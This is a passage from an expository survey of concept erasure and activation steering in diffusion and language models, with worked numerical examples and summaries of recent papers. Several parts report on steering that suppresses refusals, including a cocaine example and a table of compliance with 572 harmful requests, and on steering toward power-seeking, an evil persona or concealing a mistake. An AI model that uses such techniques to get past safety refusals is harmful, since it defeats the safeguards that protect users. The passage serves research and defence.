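SAeUron erased everything, but its images matched their prompts poorly. CeFlune and STEREO seem to have done almost no damage, which is hard to reconcile with the damage that Lu and colleagues found for STEREO. The CLIP score may not be sensitive enough to detect it. In Lu and colleagues' tests on unrelated concepts, STEREO scored only 2.2 points lower than UCE on CLIP, but the classifier recognised the right object 22 percentage points less often. Even a one-point drop in CLIP score could therefore mean considerable damage.

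Other papers from 2026 describe the same trade-off. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026) compares methods on artistic styles and reports that ESD erases strongly but harms picture quality, while RECE and another method, SPEED, preserve quality but sometimes fail to erase. The paper's own method reportedly erases up to 100 celebrities at once while preserving quality. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) points out that most benchmarks test how strongly a method erases a concept, but seldom whether the model can still draw things that look similar. It is also not always clear how much a method should erase. Lu and colleagues ask whether erasing Van Gogh should also remove related styles, such as Edvard Munch's.

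The amount of erasure needed depends on the purpose. If an artist objects that typing her name produces imitations of her work, UCE or ESD-x gives her most of what she wants. A company that publishes a model's weights and wants nobody to make sexual images with it needs a method that comes closer to destroying the concept, and has to accept that the model's other images will get worse.

Most of this evidence comes from a model released in 2022. *Consistency-Preserving Concept Erasure via Unsafe-Safe Pairing and Directional Fisher-Weighted Adaptation* (2026) tests newer models such as FLUX.1, but only on erasing nudity. Some methods will also be hard to apply to newer models. According to *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026), UCE works on any design with the right kind of cross-attention tables, whereas MACE, which can erase up to 100 concepts, depends on the denoising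 schedule of diffusion models and can't be used on models that generate an image token by token. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) uses training on a reward to erase concepts from flow-matching models, which have followed the older diffusion design.

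## How does activation steering change what a model produces?

Activation steering lasts for a single run, whereas erasing a concept or rewriting a fact changes the model for everyone who uses it. A program usually adds the same vector at every token while the model runs, and the next run can omit the vector or double it.

In an early precursor to activation steering, Cui and colleagues dimmed the lamps in the bedroom generator's images by overwriting one activation in the lamp channel. A language model seldom has a single number for the concept a designer cares about, so researchers look for a direction instead, which is a combination of many numbers that rises and falls with the concept.

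### Concepts as directions

An activation with 4,096 numbers is a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions. According to the linear representation hypothesis, many concepts correspond to directions in that space. Moving the point in one direction makes the text more cheerful and in another makes it more French, and the direction for "more cheerful" is roughly the same whatever the text is about. Researchers had found the same kind of structure in word vectors by 2013, where the step from "man" to "woman" is close to the step from "king" to "queen".

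In *From Weights to Activations*, Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) trace how later work made the hypothesis precise. A concept can have a direction for reading, which a simple program can use to detect the concept in the activations, and a direction for writing, which changes the output when added to the activations. A 2024 analysis of Meta's Llama 2 showed that the two directions agree when angles are measured in a suitable way.

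The hypothesis may well fail for some concepts, layers or models. Ostermann and colleagues rely only on a weaker claim, that the structure is close enough to linear for an added vector to have a predictable effect. Successful steering is poor evidence for anything stronger. Hase and colleagues found that editing a layer can change a fact that tracing had located elsewhere. Similarly, adding a large enough vector can change a model's answers even if the model normally represents the concept differently.

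### Finding a vector and adding it

*Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan, 2026) describes a typical procedure. Suppose the concept is fear of marriage.

1. The researchers take 400 short statements, such as "Life is what you make of it", and write a prompt for each that asks the model for its thoughts. Half of the prompts begin with an extra instruction to play someone who is afraid of marriage.
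2. A program runs the model on every prompt and records the residual stream after each layer, at one token near the end of the prompt, where the vector can reflect everything before it.
3. The program averages the activations for each half and subtracts one average from the other. Whatever the statements themselves contribute should mostly cancel, which leaves the effect of the instruction.
4. Someone chooses the layers to steer and the steering strength α.
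5. When the model answers a new prompt, without the instruction, the program replaces the activation h at every token of the chosen layers with

h + αv

where v is the steering vector for that layer. A positive α strengthens the concept and a negative one suppresses it.

Davarmanesh and colleagues prefer a more elaborate version of the third step, but they also tested the plain difference of means. The fourth step is the least scientific. Some researchers steer a single layer, and others steer nearly all of them. The right strength varies with the concept and the model, so researchers find it by trying several values.

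### An example with two numbers

Suppose activations have only two numbers. The average is (4, 2) with the instruction and (1, 2) without it, so

v = (4, 2) − (1, 2) = (3, 0)

A user now asks the model whether it would like to get married, and the activation just before the answer is (2, 1). With a strength of 0.5, steering turns it into

(2, 1) + 0.5 × (3, 0) = (3.5, 1)

Suppose the last table of weights computes the log-odds of "No" against "Yes" as 0.8 times the first number minus 0.2 times the second. Before steering, the log-odds are 1.6 − 0.2 = 1.4, so the model answers "No" 80% of the time. After steering, they are 2.8 − 0.2 = 2.6, so it answers "No" 93% of the time. Steering raises the log-odds by 1.2, which multiplies the odds by e^1.2, or about 3.3.

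If w is the readout (0.8, −0.2), steering raises the log-odds by α(w · v), which doesn't depend on the activation. So in this simplified model, steering multiplies the odds by the same factor for every prompt, much as a reward did in the earlier example with bedrooms. Doubling the strength squares the factor, to about 11. At a strength of 5, steering adds 12 to the log-odds, so the 1.4 from the user's question hardly matters.

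In a real model, several layers usually lie between the added vector and the readout. Each layer responds differently to the changed activation, and normalisation rescales the result. The factor therefore varies from prompt to prompt, and nobody can read it off the weights beforehand.

### Adding, removing and capping

Adding a vector is the most common kind of steering, but a designer may instead want to remove a concept or keep it within limits. Both operations use u, which is v scaled to length one, here (1, 0). The dot product h · u measures how much of the concept an activation h contains. For h = (2, 1), it is 2.

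Removing the direction subtracts exactly that amount:

h − (h · u)u

This turns (2, 1) into (0, 1). Capping subtracts only whatever exceeds a limit c:

h − max(0, h · u − c)u

With a limit of 1.5, (2, 1) becomes (1.5, 1). The table compares all three on the example and on the two averages that produced the vector. Each cell gives the activation after the change and the probability of "No".

| Change | Average without the instruction | Example | Average with the instruction |
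|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 2), 60% | (2, 1), 80% | (4, 2), 94% |
| Add 0.5v | (2.5, 2), 83% | (3.5, 1), 93% | (5.5, 2), 98% |
| Remove the direction | (0, 2), 40% | (0, 1), 45% | (0, 2), 40% |
| Cap at 1.5 | (1, 2), 60% | (1.5, 1), 73% | (1.5, 2), 69% |

Adding v moves every activation by the same distance, while removing its direction moves each activation by whatever distance brings its component along that direction to zero. That component then no longer carries information about whether the instruction was there. However, prompts without the instruction contain 1 unit of the concept on average, so removal also changes them, lowering the probability of "No" from 60% to 40%. Subtracting v at full strength moves the average activation with the instruction to the average without it, as intended, but it also moves the average without it to (−2, 2), where the probability of "No" is only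 12%.

Capping doesn't affect ordinary prompts unless their activations exceed the limit, so it suits a trait that someone wants to restrain but not remove. A floor raises activations that contain too little of the concept. Clamping sets the amount of the concept to a fixed value for every token.

### One pair of prompts or many?

Activation addition, a method from 2023, builds a steering vector from only two prompts. The vector is the difference between the model's activations for, say, "Love" and "Hate". This takes very little compute, but the vector always includes differences between the prompts that have nothing to do with the concept.

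The averages in the example could have come from two pairs of prompts, one with activations (5, 3) and (1, 1) and the other with (3, 1) and (1, 3). Subtracting within each pair gives the vectors (4, 2) and (2, −2). Both are positive in the first number, where the concept is. The second numbers reflect incidental differences between the prompts, which happen to be equal and opposite here, so the average of the two vectors is (3, 0).

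Contrastive activation addition averages over many pairs for this reason. Ostermann and colleagues report that vectors in the residual stream can turn sycophancy, a model's habit of agreeing with its user, up or down about as effectively as fine-tuning, without lowering scores on general knowledge. But averaging can't remove a difference that all the pairs share. If every prompt about fear of marriage is longer than the prompts without it, as happens when researchers add an instruction at the front, the vector may partly represent the length or position of the text.

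Researchers can also find the vector by gradient descent, adjusting it until the model gives the desired answers while keeping the weights fixed. ROME finds the value for a new fact this way. A learned vector takes more computation than a difference of means, which needs only contrasting sets of inputs, and it also requires examples of the right behaviour.

### Steering fewer numbers

Most of the residual stream has nothing to do with any one concept, so several methods steer a smaller part of the model. Inference-time intervention, from 2023, picks the attention heads whose activations best distinguish true statements from false ones and adds a vector only there. It is best known for making a model's answers more truthful on TruthfulQA, and Ostermann and colleagues add that general benchmark performance did not suffer. The result is now mostly of historical interest, because TruthfulQA has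 become a weak test.

In *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) steered individual numbers in a model's activations. They took one attention head, which outputs 128 numbers, from the 27th layer of a 7-billion-weight Llama 2 chat model, and tested the model on yes-or-no questions from the BoolQ dataset. Without steering, the model got 70.5% right. Inference-time intervention on this head raised that to 71.6%, and a newer method, SADI, raised it to 73.7%. Steering only the 84th of the head's 128 numbers raised it to 74.5%.

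That number was the best of the 32 they tried in this head, so some of its lead is probably luck. The spread is more convincing, because some of the other numbers made the model worse. The next table of weights multiplies each number by its own column and adds up the results, so each number pushes the model towards its own set of words. Raising the 84th favoured "yes" on a question where "yes" was right, and raising two others favoured wrong or irrelevant words. When Feng and colleagues turned a number up to extreme strengths, the model's predictions settled on the words it promotes, as we would expect from the 12 in the example.

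Their method, AUSteer, chooses its targets by counting. For each number, it checks how often the activation is higher in the good example of a pair than in the bad one. In the two pairs above, the first number is higher both times, for a score of 100%, and the second is higher once and lower once, for 50%. AUSteer would steer the first. It also multiplies instead of adding:

new value = old value × (1 + γ)

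where γ grows with the score. With γ = 0.5, the example (2, 1) becomes (3, 1), while an activation that starts with a zero there stays at zero. The change therefore depends on how active the number already was. AUSteer steers at most 100 numbers, compared with the hundreds or thousands that the older methods change together.

### A dictionary of directions

All of these methods start from a concept that somebody has chosen. Sparse autoencoders start from the activations. An autoencoder of this kind is a second network, trained without labels to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

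h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here b is a constant vector, the d's are the directions, and each f measures how active its direction is. For any token, nearly all the f's are zero. The directions are called features, and people work out what a feature stands for by looking at the texts that activate it. To steer the model, a program adds a multiple of a feature's direction to the activation or clamps the feature's f to a chosen value.

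Anthropic gave the most famous demonstration in 2024. Its researchers found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of their Claude models and amplified it, which made the model bring up the bridge in its answers. The company let the public talk to this version, which it called Golden Gate Claude.

The drawback is that somebody has to train the autoencoder and then search its many concepts for the one they want. In MIT News' *Exposing biases, moods, personalities, and abstract concepts hidden in large language models*, MIT mathematician Adityanarayanan Radhakrishnan compares the approach to fishing with a big net when you want one species. Feng and colleagues note that ready-made autoencoders exist for only a few model families, such as Llama 3.1 and Google's Gemma 2. However, a dictionary can contain concepts that nobody would have thought to write contrasting prompts for.

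### Bait for one kind of fish

Radhakrishnan's own group goes after one concept at a time. Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, use an algorithm called a Recursive Feature Machine. They first train a predictor f that takes an activation and estimates whether the concept is present, by comparing the activation with labelled examples. At each example, the gradient ∇f points in the direction in which a small change to the activation would change the estimate most. The program then computes the matrix

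M = average of ∇f ∇fᵀ over the examples

The method then retrains the predictor, using the matrix M to measure distances between activations so that directions that affected the estimate count for more. After a few rounds, it takes the top eigenvector of M as the steering vector, since this is the direction along which the estimate is most sensitive overall.

The top eigenvector of M can reveal a direction that a linear method misses. Suppose that the gradient is (2, 0) at one example and (−2, 0) at another, because the concept is strongest at a middle value of the first coordinate. The average gradient is zero, but each example adds the same matrix to M, with a 4 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere, so the top eigenvector is still (1, 0). An eigenvector has no inherent sign, so the program must also determine which way along it increases the concept. The steering itself is still linear,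 since the program adds one vector per layer at every token.

Beaglehole and colleagues could also steer a model towards two concepts at once by adding the concepts' vectors. One combination produced dishonest answers in Shakespearean English. They report that earlier attempts to combine vectors in this way failed.

In February 2026, the group published a larger study in *Science* of 512 concepts in five classes. MIT News gives examples of each: fears (marriage, insects, buttons), experts (a medievalist), moods (boastful, detachedly amused), fondness for a place (Boston, Kuala Lumpur) and personas (Ada Lovelace). In one test, the researchers strengthened the concept "conspiracy theorist" in a model that can interpret pictures, then asked it about the Blue Marble, the Apollo 17 photograph of the Earth. The model explained the picture as a conspiracy theorist would. According to UC San Diego's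 *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements*, finding a concept and steering towards it took under a minute on a single graphics card, with fewer than 500 training examples.

Steering improved a model's translations of code from Python to C++. More alarmingly, suppressing the concept of refusal got a model to explain how to use cocaine. Developers who publish a model's weights should assume that somebody will try to suppress refusals this way.

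### The choice of token

The group tried 512 concepts, but the method did not work on all of them. Davarmanesh and colleagues, who include Radhakrishnan, reran it on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights and counted it as successful on only 49.3% of the concepts. They traced much of the failure to the choice of token at which the program records the activations in the second step.

Every prompt to this model ends with the same four tokens, which mark where the model's reply begins: an opening marker, the word "assistant", a closing marker and a line break. The *Science* study used the closing marker throughout. The table shows the percentage of concepts steered successfully when the program uses the opening marker, the closing marker, or a token chosen separately for each layer.

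| Class of concept | Opening marker | Closing marker | Chosen per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fears | 74.5 | 10.3 | 72.7 |
| Places | 76.7 | 20.0 | 77.9 |
| Personas | 46.4 | 62.5 | 62.7 |
| Experts | 36.3 | 54.7 | 78.6 |
| Moods | 72.5 | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| Average | 61.3 | 49.3 | 78.2 |

A failure to steer is weak evidence that a model doesn't represent a concept. The model and the training prompts were the same in every column, yet someone who had tried only the closing marker might have concluded that Llama has no direction for most fears.

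Davarmanesh and colleagues choose the token using the model's attention, the weights with which one token draws information from others. At each layer, they take whichever of the four tokens attends most to the added instruction. They also use this attention to improve the labels. An instruction to play someone afraid of snakes matters a lot when the question is about your greatest fear and hardly at all when it's about the colour of the sky, but the older method labels both prompts 1. Replacing the 1 with the amount of attention to the instruction raised the success rate above 90%, and the full method reached about 95%.

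Attention also helps to choose which layers to steer. In a test on 25 concepts, steering all the layers worked best for the 8-billion-weight model, although attention was strongest in layers 5 to 20, which fits a common belief that the middle of a model is the best place to steer. For a Llama model with 70 billion weights, steering about 70 layers worked best, and steering half the layers worked nearly as well. The useful layers were mostly towards the front in the large Llama model and towards the back in the Qwen models, so a choice of layers that works for one family may fail for another.

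### Larger models and other languages

The *Science* study found newer and larger models more steerable. That would be useful, because the models people use most are large and new, but the researchers couldn't test closed models such as Claude. An informal experiment in the post *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* suggests instead that larger models are harder to steer. When steered toward wrong answers to factual questions, small models produced them fairly easily, while larger ones became incoherent before giving a wrong answer.

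These results may not conflict. A model can play a boastful medievalist without contradicting anything it has learned, and models do so readily when asked. To give a false answer, a model has to override what it has learned about the fact, and a large model may well have learned it in more ways than a small one. The post covers only a few questions and one simple way of finding vectors, so I wouldn't put much weight on it, but it is a reason not to assume that what works for moods and personas will also work for beliefs.

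The *Science* study also reports that steering works in languages other than English, including Chinese and Hindi, as expected if a direction represents a concept rather than particular English words. However, the match between languages is only partial. *Improving Multilingual Language Models by Aligning Representations through Steering* (2025) tested a vector learned in one language on others and found that it worked better the more similarly the model represented the two languages.

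### Steering only some prompts

A vector added to every token affects every conversation. A company that wants its chatbot to decline legal questions doesn't want it to decline recipes as well, and ordinary steering towards refusal would push it to do both. Conditional steering adds a test:

h + αv if h · c > θ, and otherwise h

The vector c is a second direction, used to detect inputs that should be steered, and θ is a threshold. Suppose the second number in the example rises when a prompt is about the law, so c = (0, 1), and θ is 1.5. The activation (2, 1) then stays unchanged, while (2, 3) becomes (3.5, 3). In practice the program can test the prompt once, before the model starts its reply, and steer the whole reply or none of it.

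Conditional steering depends on the accuracy of its detector. Beaglehole and colleagues built detectors from the same kind of directions and tested them on several sets of true and false statements by language models. On one set, the detector recognised invented content with 93.8% accuracy, compared with 65.2% for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that they asked to judge the same texts. On another, GPT-4o reached 66.9% and the detector only 68.4%. If a detector were only that accurate, conditional steering would often act on prompts it should leave alone and miss those it should change.

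The fact edits described earlier closely resemble conditional steering. A ROME edit that makes a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome in effect adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, at a strength that depends on how closely the current token resembles "Eiffel Tower". This condition is built into the weights and has no threshold.

### Pictures and music

Steering by directions began with images. Early work on GANs, as Ostermann and colleagues recount, found that moving the latent code along a fixed direction changes one attribute of the picture. If z is the code for a face and v is the direction for smiling, the generator draws the same face with a broader smile as α increases in

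z + αv

The latent code is the network's input, so changing it steers the network from the first step. The lamp channel is deeper in the network. Shi and colleagues similarly changed the activations of diffusion models that were supposed to have lost a concept, and the models generated cats and nudity again.

As with text, steering appeals to designers because they can adjust the strength of a change and don't have to describe it in words. This suits music well, since few people could describe a chord precisely enough for a prompt. *Steering Autoregressive Music Generation with Recursive Feature Machines* applies the algorithm from the *Science* study to MusicGen, a music generator. It finds directions for particular notes and chords and adds them while the model generates music, without changing its weights.

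### A change that lasts one run

Ostermann and colleagues argue that steering should count as a way to adapt models, alongside fine-tuning and prompting, and not just as a tool for studying them. They define adaptation as anything that reliably and systematically changes a model's behaviour to meet new requirements. They picture the model's computation as a path through a landscape, where fine-tuning reshapes the landscape, prompting picks the starting point, and steering deflects the path.

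Fine-tuning and editing change a model's weights, so undoing them means going back to a saved copy. A steering vector is stored separately from the weights and takes up little space. Llama 3.1 8B has 8 billion weights, but a set of steering vectors for all 32 of its layers, with 4,096 numbers per layer, has only about 131,000 numbers. A company could keep thousands of these sets, load a different one for each customer, and change the steering strength halfway through a conversation.

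Mathematically the border is thinner than that suggests. Adding the same vector at every token is what a bias does, a constant that many networks add to a layer's output anyway. A developer who never wanted to switch a vector off could store it as one. Removing a direction also has an equivalent in the weights. If W is a table that writes into the residual stream, replacing it with

(I − uuᵀ)W

where I is the identity matrix, stops it from writing anything along u. Do this to every such table, and to the tokens' starting vectors, and the model behaves as if a program were removing the direction on every run. What makes steering different in practice is that people can decide about it each time.

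Ostermann and colleagues compare the methods on eight criteria, including reliability and how easily the change can be undone. Steering does well on reversibility, and on specificity because it changes little besides the intended behaviour. The ratings for combining several vectors are mixed. Two vectors at right angles don't interfere with each other, but adding the vector (2, 2) also shifts the model's activations in the direction of (3, 0).

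I think the good rating for specificity is generous, since the same paper lists entangled concepts and unintended effects among the open problems. The paper also acknowledges that its ratings summarise other people's papers rather than new experiments. Its advice on choosing a method still seems sound. Fine-tuning suits changes that should be permanent and apply everywhere, prompting suits quick experiments, and steering suits changes that are temporary or depend on the context.

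Steering also requires access that most users don't have. Anyone can type a prompt, but to add a vector, a user has to run the model themselves or persuade the company that runs it to offer the option.

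## Does steering push a model outside its normal states, and at what cost?

Most possible activation vectors correspond to no prompt, as an earlier section explained, but that leaves open whether the vectors people actually add lead to such states. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, argue that practically all of them do. A function is surjective if it reaches every point of its target space. The function here takes a prompt to the activations it produces, and they claim that steered activations are almost surely among the points it misses. ("Almost surely" is the mathematical term for "with probability one".)

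A random vector is the easiest case. Suppose a program steers only the last token of a prompt s, and r(s) is the activation there. The steered activation r(s) + v equals the activation of another prompt s′ only if

v = r(s′) − r(s)

So each pair of prompts allows exactly one vector. Even if prompts could be any length, we could number all the pairs 1, 2, 3 and so on, but the possible vectors form a continuum. A vector drawn at random from that continuum has probability zero of being one that a pair of prompts allows.

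Real steering vectors are not random. A program computes them from the model's own activations, so a match might conceivably be built in. Mishra and colleagues therefore put the randomness into the weights, which start out random before training. Once the prompts are fixed, the steering vector and all the activations depend only on the weights Θ, and so does the squared distance between a steered activation r̃(s) and an ordinary one:

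g(Θ) = ‖r(s′) − r̃(s)‖²

Near every point, this function equals its Taylor series, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of probability zero. Mishra and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing, for every pair of prompts, a setting of the weights where the distance isn't zero. They rely on earlier work by Nikolaou and colleagues, who proved that two different prompts almost surely produce different activations and that a finite amount of ordinary training preserves this. Mishra and colleagues also prove that if somebody deliberately chooses a vector to force a match at one token, the activations almost surely differ again at the next.

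### How much is an exact match worth?

The theorem concerns exact equality, which is a very weak standard. It would still hold for a steering vector multiplied by one billionth, although the model's answers would almost certainly stay the same. Two ordinary prompts that differ by a full stop also never produce exactly the same activations, yet the model may answer both in the same words.

The theorem doesn't rule out near matches either. If a model's activation were a single number, every prompt produced a fraction, and steering added √2, then no prompt could reproduce a steered state, because a fraction plus √2 is never a fraction. But some fractions are within a billionth of the steered state, and a prompt that produced one would work just as well. Mishra and colleagues leave near matches to future work and acknowledge that the theorem ignores rounding, though computers store activations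 with limited precision.

The answer therefore depends on how far steered activations are from ordinary ones, and only small experiments have tested this. Mishra and colleagues tested three models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 0.5 billion to 1 billion weights. They used one vector that stops a model from refusing requests and another that gives it an evil persona, and tested each vector on ten prompts.

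The SipIt algorithm recovers a prompt from its activations. It tries tokens from the vocabulary until one produces the activation recorded at the first position, then fixes that token and moves to the next position. With ordinary activations, SipIt recovered the prompts on all three models. With steered activations, it failed at the first token every time, because even the closest token's activation was far from the recorded one. When SipIt accepted the closest token anyway and continued, it mostly rebuilt the original prompt, and the model answered that prompt as it would without steering. So steering had moved the activations away from those of the original prompt, but they were no closer to those of any other prompt the search considered.

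However, the search covered relatively few prompts. At the first position, it compared a steered activation only with the activations of single tokens. It included no prompts of a different length, such as a page of text describing an evil character.

To test longer prompts, the researchers put up to 64 examples of harmful questions and compliant answers before the question. With 32 or 64 examples, the Llama model often stopped refusing, as it does under steering, but its activations were further from the steered ones than with no examples. In the other two models, the distance grew only slightly. Any long text before a question changes the activations, so some of the extra distance may be unrelated to refusal. The result still suggests that a prompt and a steering vector can produce the same behaviour through different activations.

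### Different state, same text

A prompt can easily produce the same text as a steered model, even if no prompt reproduces the steered model's activations. Mishra and colleagues demonstrate this by pasting a steered answer into a prompt and telling the small Llama model to copy it. The model copied it word for word, but its activations still differed from the steered ones. At one point they write that no real prompt exhibits the steered behaviour, but this claim goes well beyond their theorem and doesn't fit the copying result.

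They also compared steering with a cruder trick, making the model begin its reply with "Here". The table shows how often each model then complied with 572 harmful requests.

| Model | No intervention | Reply begins with "Here" | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 47.7% | 77.4% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.7% | 98.1% | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.8% | 92.8% | 99.0% |
| Llama 3 8B with adversarial training | 0% | 0% | 91.0% |

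The program counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as compliance, so all these figures are probably too high. In the first three rows, steering produced little more compliance than forcing one word did. The last row is for a model with extra training to withstand disturbances to its activations. It never complied when the word was forced, but it complied nine times in ten under steering.

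This last result supports the paper's practical advice better than the theorem does. Breaking refusals by steering is a danger for models with public weights, but it is weak evidence that a user who can only write prompts could break a closed model's refusals.

### Why strong steering damages text

Weak steering rarely does harm and strong steering usually produces gibberish, although no prompt would put the model in either state. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu et al., 2026) explains the difference by separating preference, which is how strongly the model leans towards the concept, from utility, which is whether it can still do the task whichever way it leans. A positive restaurant review and a negative one have the same utility but opposite preferences, while a string of happy words and stray punctuation has almost no utility.

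To measure both, they take a prompt and a pair of matched answers, one with the concept and one with its opposite. If the model gives these the probabilities P₊ and P₋, then

preference = ln (P₊ / P₋)

utility = ln [(P₊ + P₋) / (1 − P₊ − P₋)]

Both are log-odds, so they are on the same scale. Here is an invented example with two short reviews:

| Steering | Glowing review | Scathing review | Preference | Utility |
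|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 1% | 1.1 | −3.2 |
| Moderate | 3.8% | 0.2% | 2.9 | −3.2 |
| Strong | 0.038% | 0.002% | 2.9 | −7.8 |

Moderate steering moves probability from one review to the other. Strong steering leaves their ratio unchanged but makes both less likely, so the model mostly writes something else. Any other output counts as failure under the formula, even a good review in different words, so the formula probably overstates the damage when steering only changes the phrasing.

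Xu and colleagues measured these quantities on Gemma 2 with 9 billion weights and Qwen2.5 with 7 billion, over a range of steering strengths. At low strengths, preference rose roughly in a straight line, as in the simplified example of the last section, but the curve then bent and finally flattened. Utility was highest near zero strength and declined in both directions before levelling off. Beyond some point, more strength lowers utility without raising preference.

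Their explanation is that ordinary activations occupy a small, curved region of the space, and that training has adjusted the later layers to handle only activations from this region. Steering moves an activation in a straight line, so a short step stays close to the region and a long one leaves it. The farther the activation gets from the region, the less reliably the later layers turn it into text. In their model, preference depends on the distance moved along the concept's direction and on how well the later layers still work, while utility depends almost entirely on the latter.

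Curves derived from this account fit the measurements well. But Xu and colleagues assume both the region and the decline in reliability outside it, and many mechanisms would produce a curve that rises and flattens. The account does make sense of the theorem, because it ties harm to how far an activation is from the normal states. A steered activation that no prompt produces can still be close enough to those states to be harmless.

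The same curves appeared when they changed weights instead of activations, either by fine-tuning one weight matrix or by adding a low-rank LoRA update and scaling it up. So any learned change, not just steering, should show the trade-off between preference and utility when scaled up far enough. They also introduce SPLIT, a training objective that rewards preference and utility together, and report that it does better than training for the concept alone.

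### Moving attention off the wrong words

For one kind of steering, there is a more concrete account of what goes wrong. An attention head compares a query vector at the current token with a key vector at each earlier token. (These keys are part of attention, unlike the keys of a memory edit.) The score for token j is

query · keyⱼ / √d

where d is the length of the vectors, and softmax turns the scores into shares of attention. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, studied methods that add a steering vector r, with strength λ, to the query. This changes the score of token j by λ(r · keyⱼ)/√d. If the change were the same for every token, softmax would cancel it. Query steering can therefore work only by moving attention from some tokens to others.

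Suppose a maths problem includes the price of a pizza, and an attention head gives the price a score of 2 and a filler word a score of 0. The price gets 88% of the attention on these two tokens. If steering lowers the price's score by 2 and raises the filler word's by 1, the price's share falls to 27%. Something like this seems to have happened in one of Luo and colleagues' tests, where the output of a model steered towards seeking power included the false claim that the problem didn't give the price of a pizza.

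In texts of about 250 tokens, fewer than 30 tokens typically received 80% of an attention head's attention. Steering moved attention from these tokens to the others, and stronger steering moved more of it. Preventing any movement of attention, the obvious remedy, also nearly eliminated the steering effect.

The SKOP method is designed to block only harmful shifts of attention, which are those between important tokens and the others. It uses a sample of ordinary tasks to find the directions in which the two groups' keys differ most. It then removes these directions from the steering vector in the 20% of attention heads where the vector would shift the most attention. The vector can still shift attention among the important tokens.

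Luo and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B towards power-seeking, wealth-seeking and accepting correction, and a language model scored the results from 1 to 4. They also tested the steered models on following instructions, science questions, common sense and school mathematics. The table shows the average score for the three behaviours, the average for the four tests, and the mathematics score separately.

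| Method | Target behaviour | Four ordinary tests | Mathematics alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.83 | 60% | 75% |
| Contrastive activation addition | 2.46 | 20% | 14% |
| Query steering | 2.61 | 27% | 23% |
| Query steering with SKOP | 2.60 | 55% | 67% |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 2.29 | 34% | 29% |

The damage without SKOP is large, but the experiment's design exaggerates it. For each method, the researchers chose the strength that scored best on the target behaviour, regardless of its effect on the other tests. Someone who wanted a usable chatbot would not choose that strength. Still, SKOP preserved more of the model's ability than plain query steering did at every strength they tried.

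SKOP also outperformed plain query steering in longer texts. The researchers planted a fact in 16,000 tokens of other material, asked the model to find it, and steered the model to put its answer in quotation marks. The model found the fact 98% of the time without steering, 73% with plain query steering, and 88% with SKOP. It used the quotation marks in 36% of answers with plain steering and 72% with SKOP.

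This doesn't explain the damage from adding a vector to the residual stream. Adding one changes the queries, the keys and the input to every MLP at once, and Luo and colleagues leave this case to future work.

### Steering only the tokens that need it

Another way to limit the damage is to leave most tokens alone. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) train a simple classifier to tell honest from dishonest answers by their activations. The classifier supplies a direction u and a threshold m. When h · u, the amount of honesty in a token's activation h, is already above m, the program does nothing. When it is below, the program reflects the activation to the other side of the threshold:

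h + 2(m − h · u)u

With a threshold of 2, a token at 0.5 moves to 3.5, a token at 1.9 moves only to 2.1, and a token at 2.5 does not move. A second version moves every token below the threshold to one fixed target. Adding a constant vector would move all three tokens by the same amount, including the one already above the threshold.

The researchers tested these methods on Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights, far larger than most models in this literature, and repeated the tests on Qwen3.6 with 27 billion. In one test, a system prompt, the hidden instruction that comes before a conversation, told the model to conceal a mistake it had made, such as missing a security hole in a program, and a user then asked about the mistake. Steering raised Llama's honesty score to between 62 and 77 out of 100, depending on the method, with coherence at 87 to 89. In a second test, the system prompt made the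 model dismissive of people in distress, and steering raised compassion to between 71 and 78.

Constant steering did about as well as the selective methods on these scores. The researchers had picked settings that kept coherence near normal, so the coherence scores couldn't differ much. The settings didn't control for general knowledge or conversation, where constant steering did the most harm and reflection the least. In conversations of five or ten turns, constant steering also made the model repeat itself within and across replies, while the selective methods caused much less repetition.

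### Does steering beat a plain request?

Averages like these can hide large differences between inputs. Tan, Chanin and colleagues had reported by 2024 that a steering vector's effect depends heavily on the input. A vector that makes answers more honest on average might do nothing for many questions and make answers to a few less honest. Later researchers have mostly taken this variation as given and asked whether steering works better than the easiest alternative, telling the model what you want.

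The benchmark *AxBench* (2025) made this comparison on 500 concepts, taken from a list of sparse-autoencoder features for Google's Gemma 2. A language model scores each answer 0, 1 or 2 for whether it expresses the concept, whether it addresses the question and whether it is fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

An answer with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5 overall, but a zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero, so a model that brings up the Golden Gate Bridge and ignores the question gets zero. Prompting and fine-tuning both scored higher than steering, and sparse autoencoders did especially badly.

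Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, offer what they call a partial rebuttal, arguing that the autoencoders' features were poorly chosen and labelled in the benchmark. With features chosen using labelled examples, autoencoders came close to LoRA fine-tuning on the same test. This is a real improvement, but part of the appeal of autoencoders is that they don't require labelled data. The result also doesn't show that autoencoders outperform prompting.

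Some newer steering methods beat prompting on the scores *AxBench* uses. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026) tests whether they still do when more side effects are counted. Its suite, SteerScope, covers 23 methods on two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion weights. The suite's 15 measures include knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness and resistance to harmful requests. For each method with an adjustable strength, the paper plots the gain in the concept against the average of eleven kinds of damage as the strength rises.

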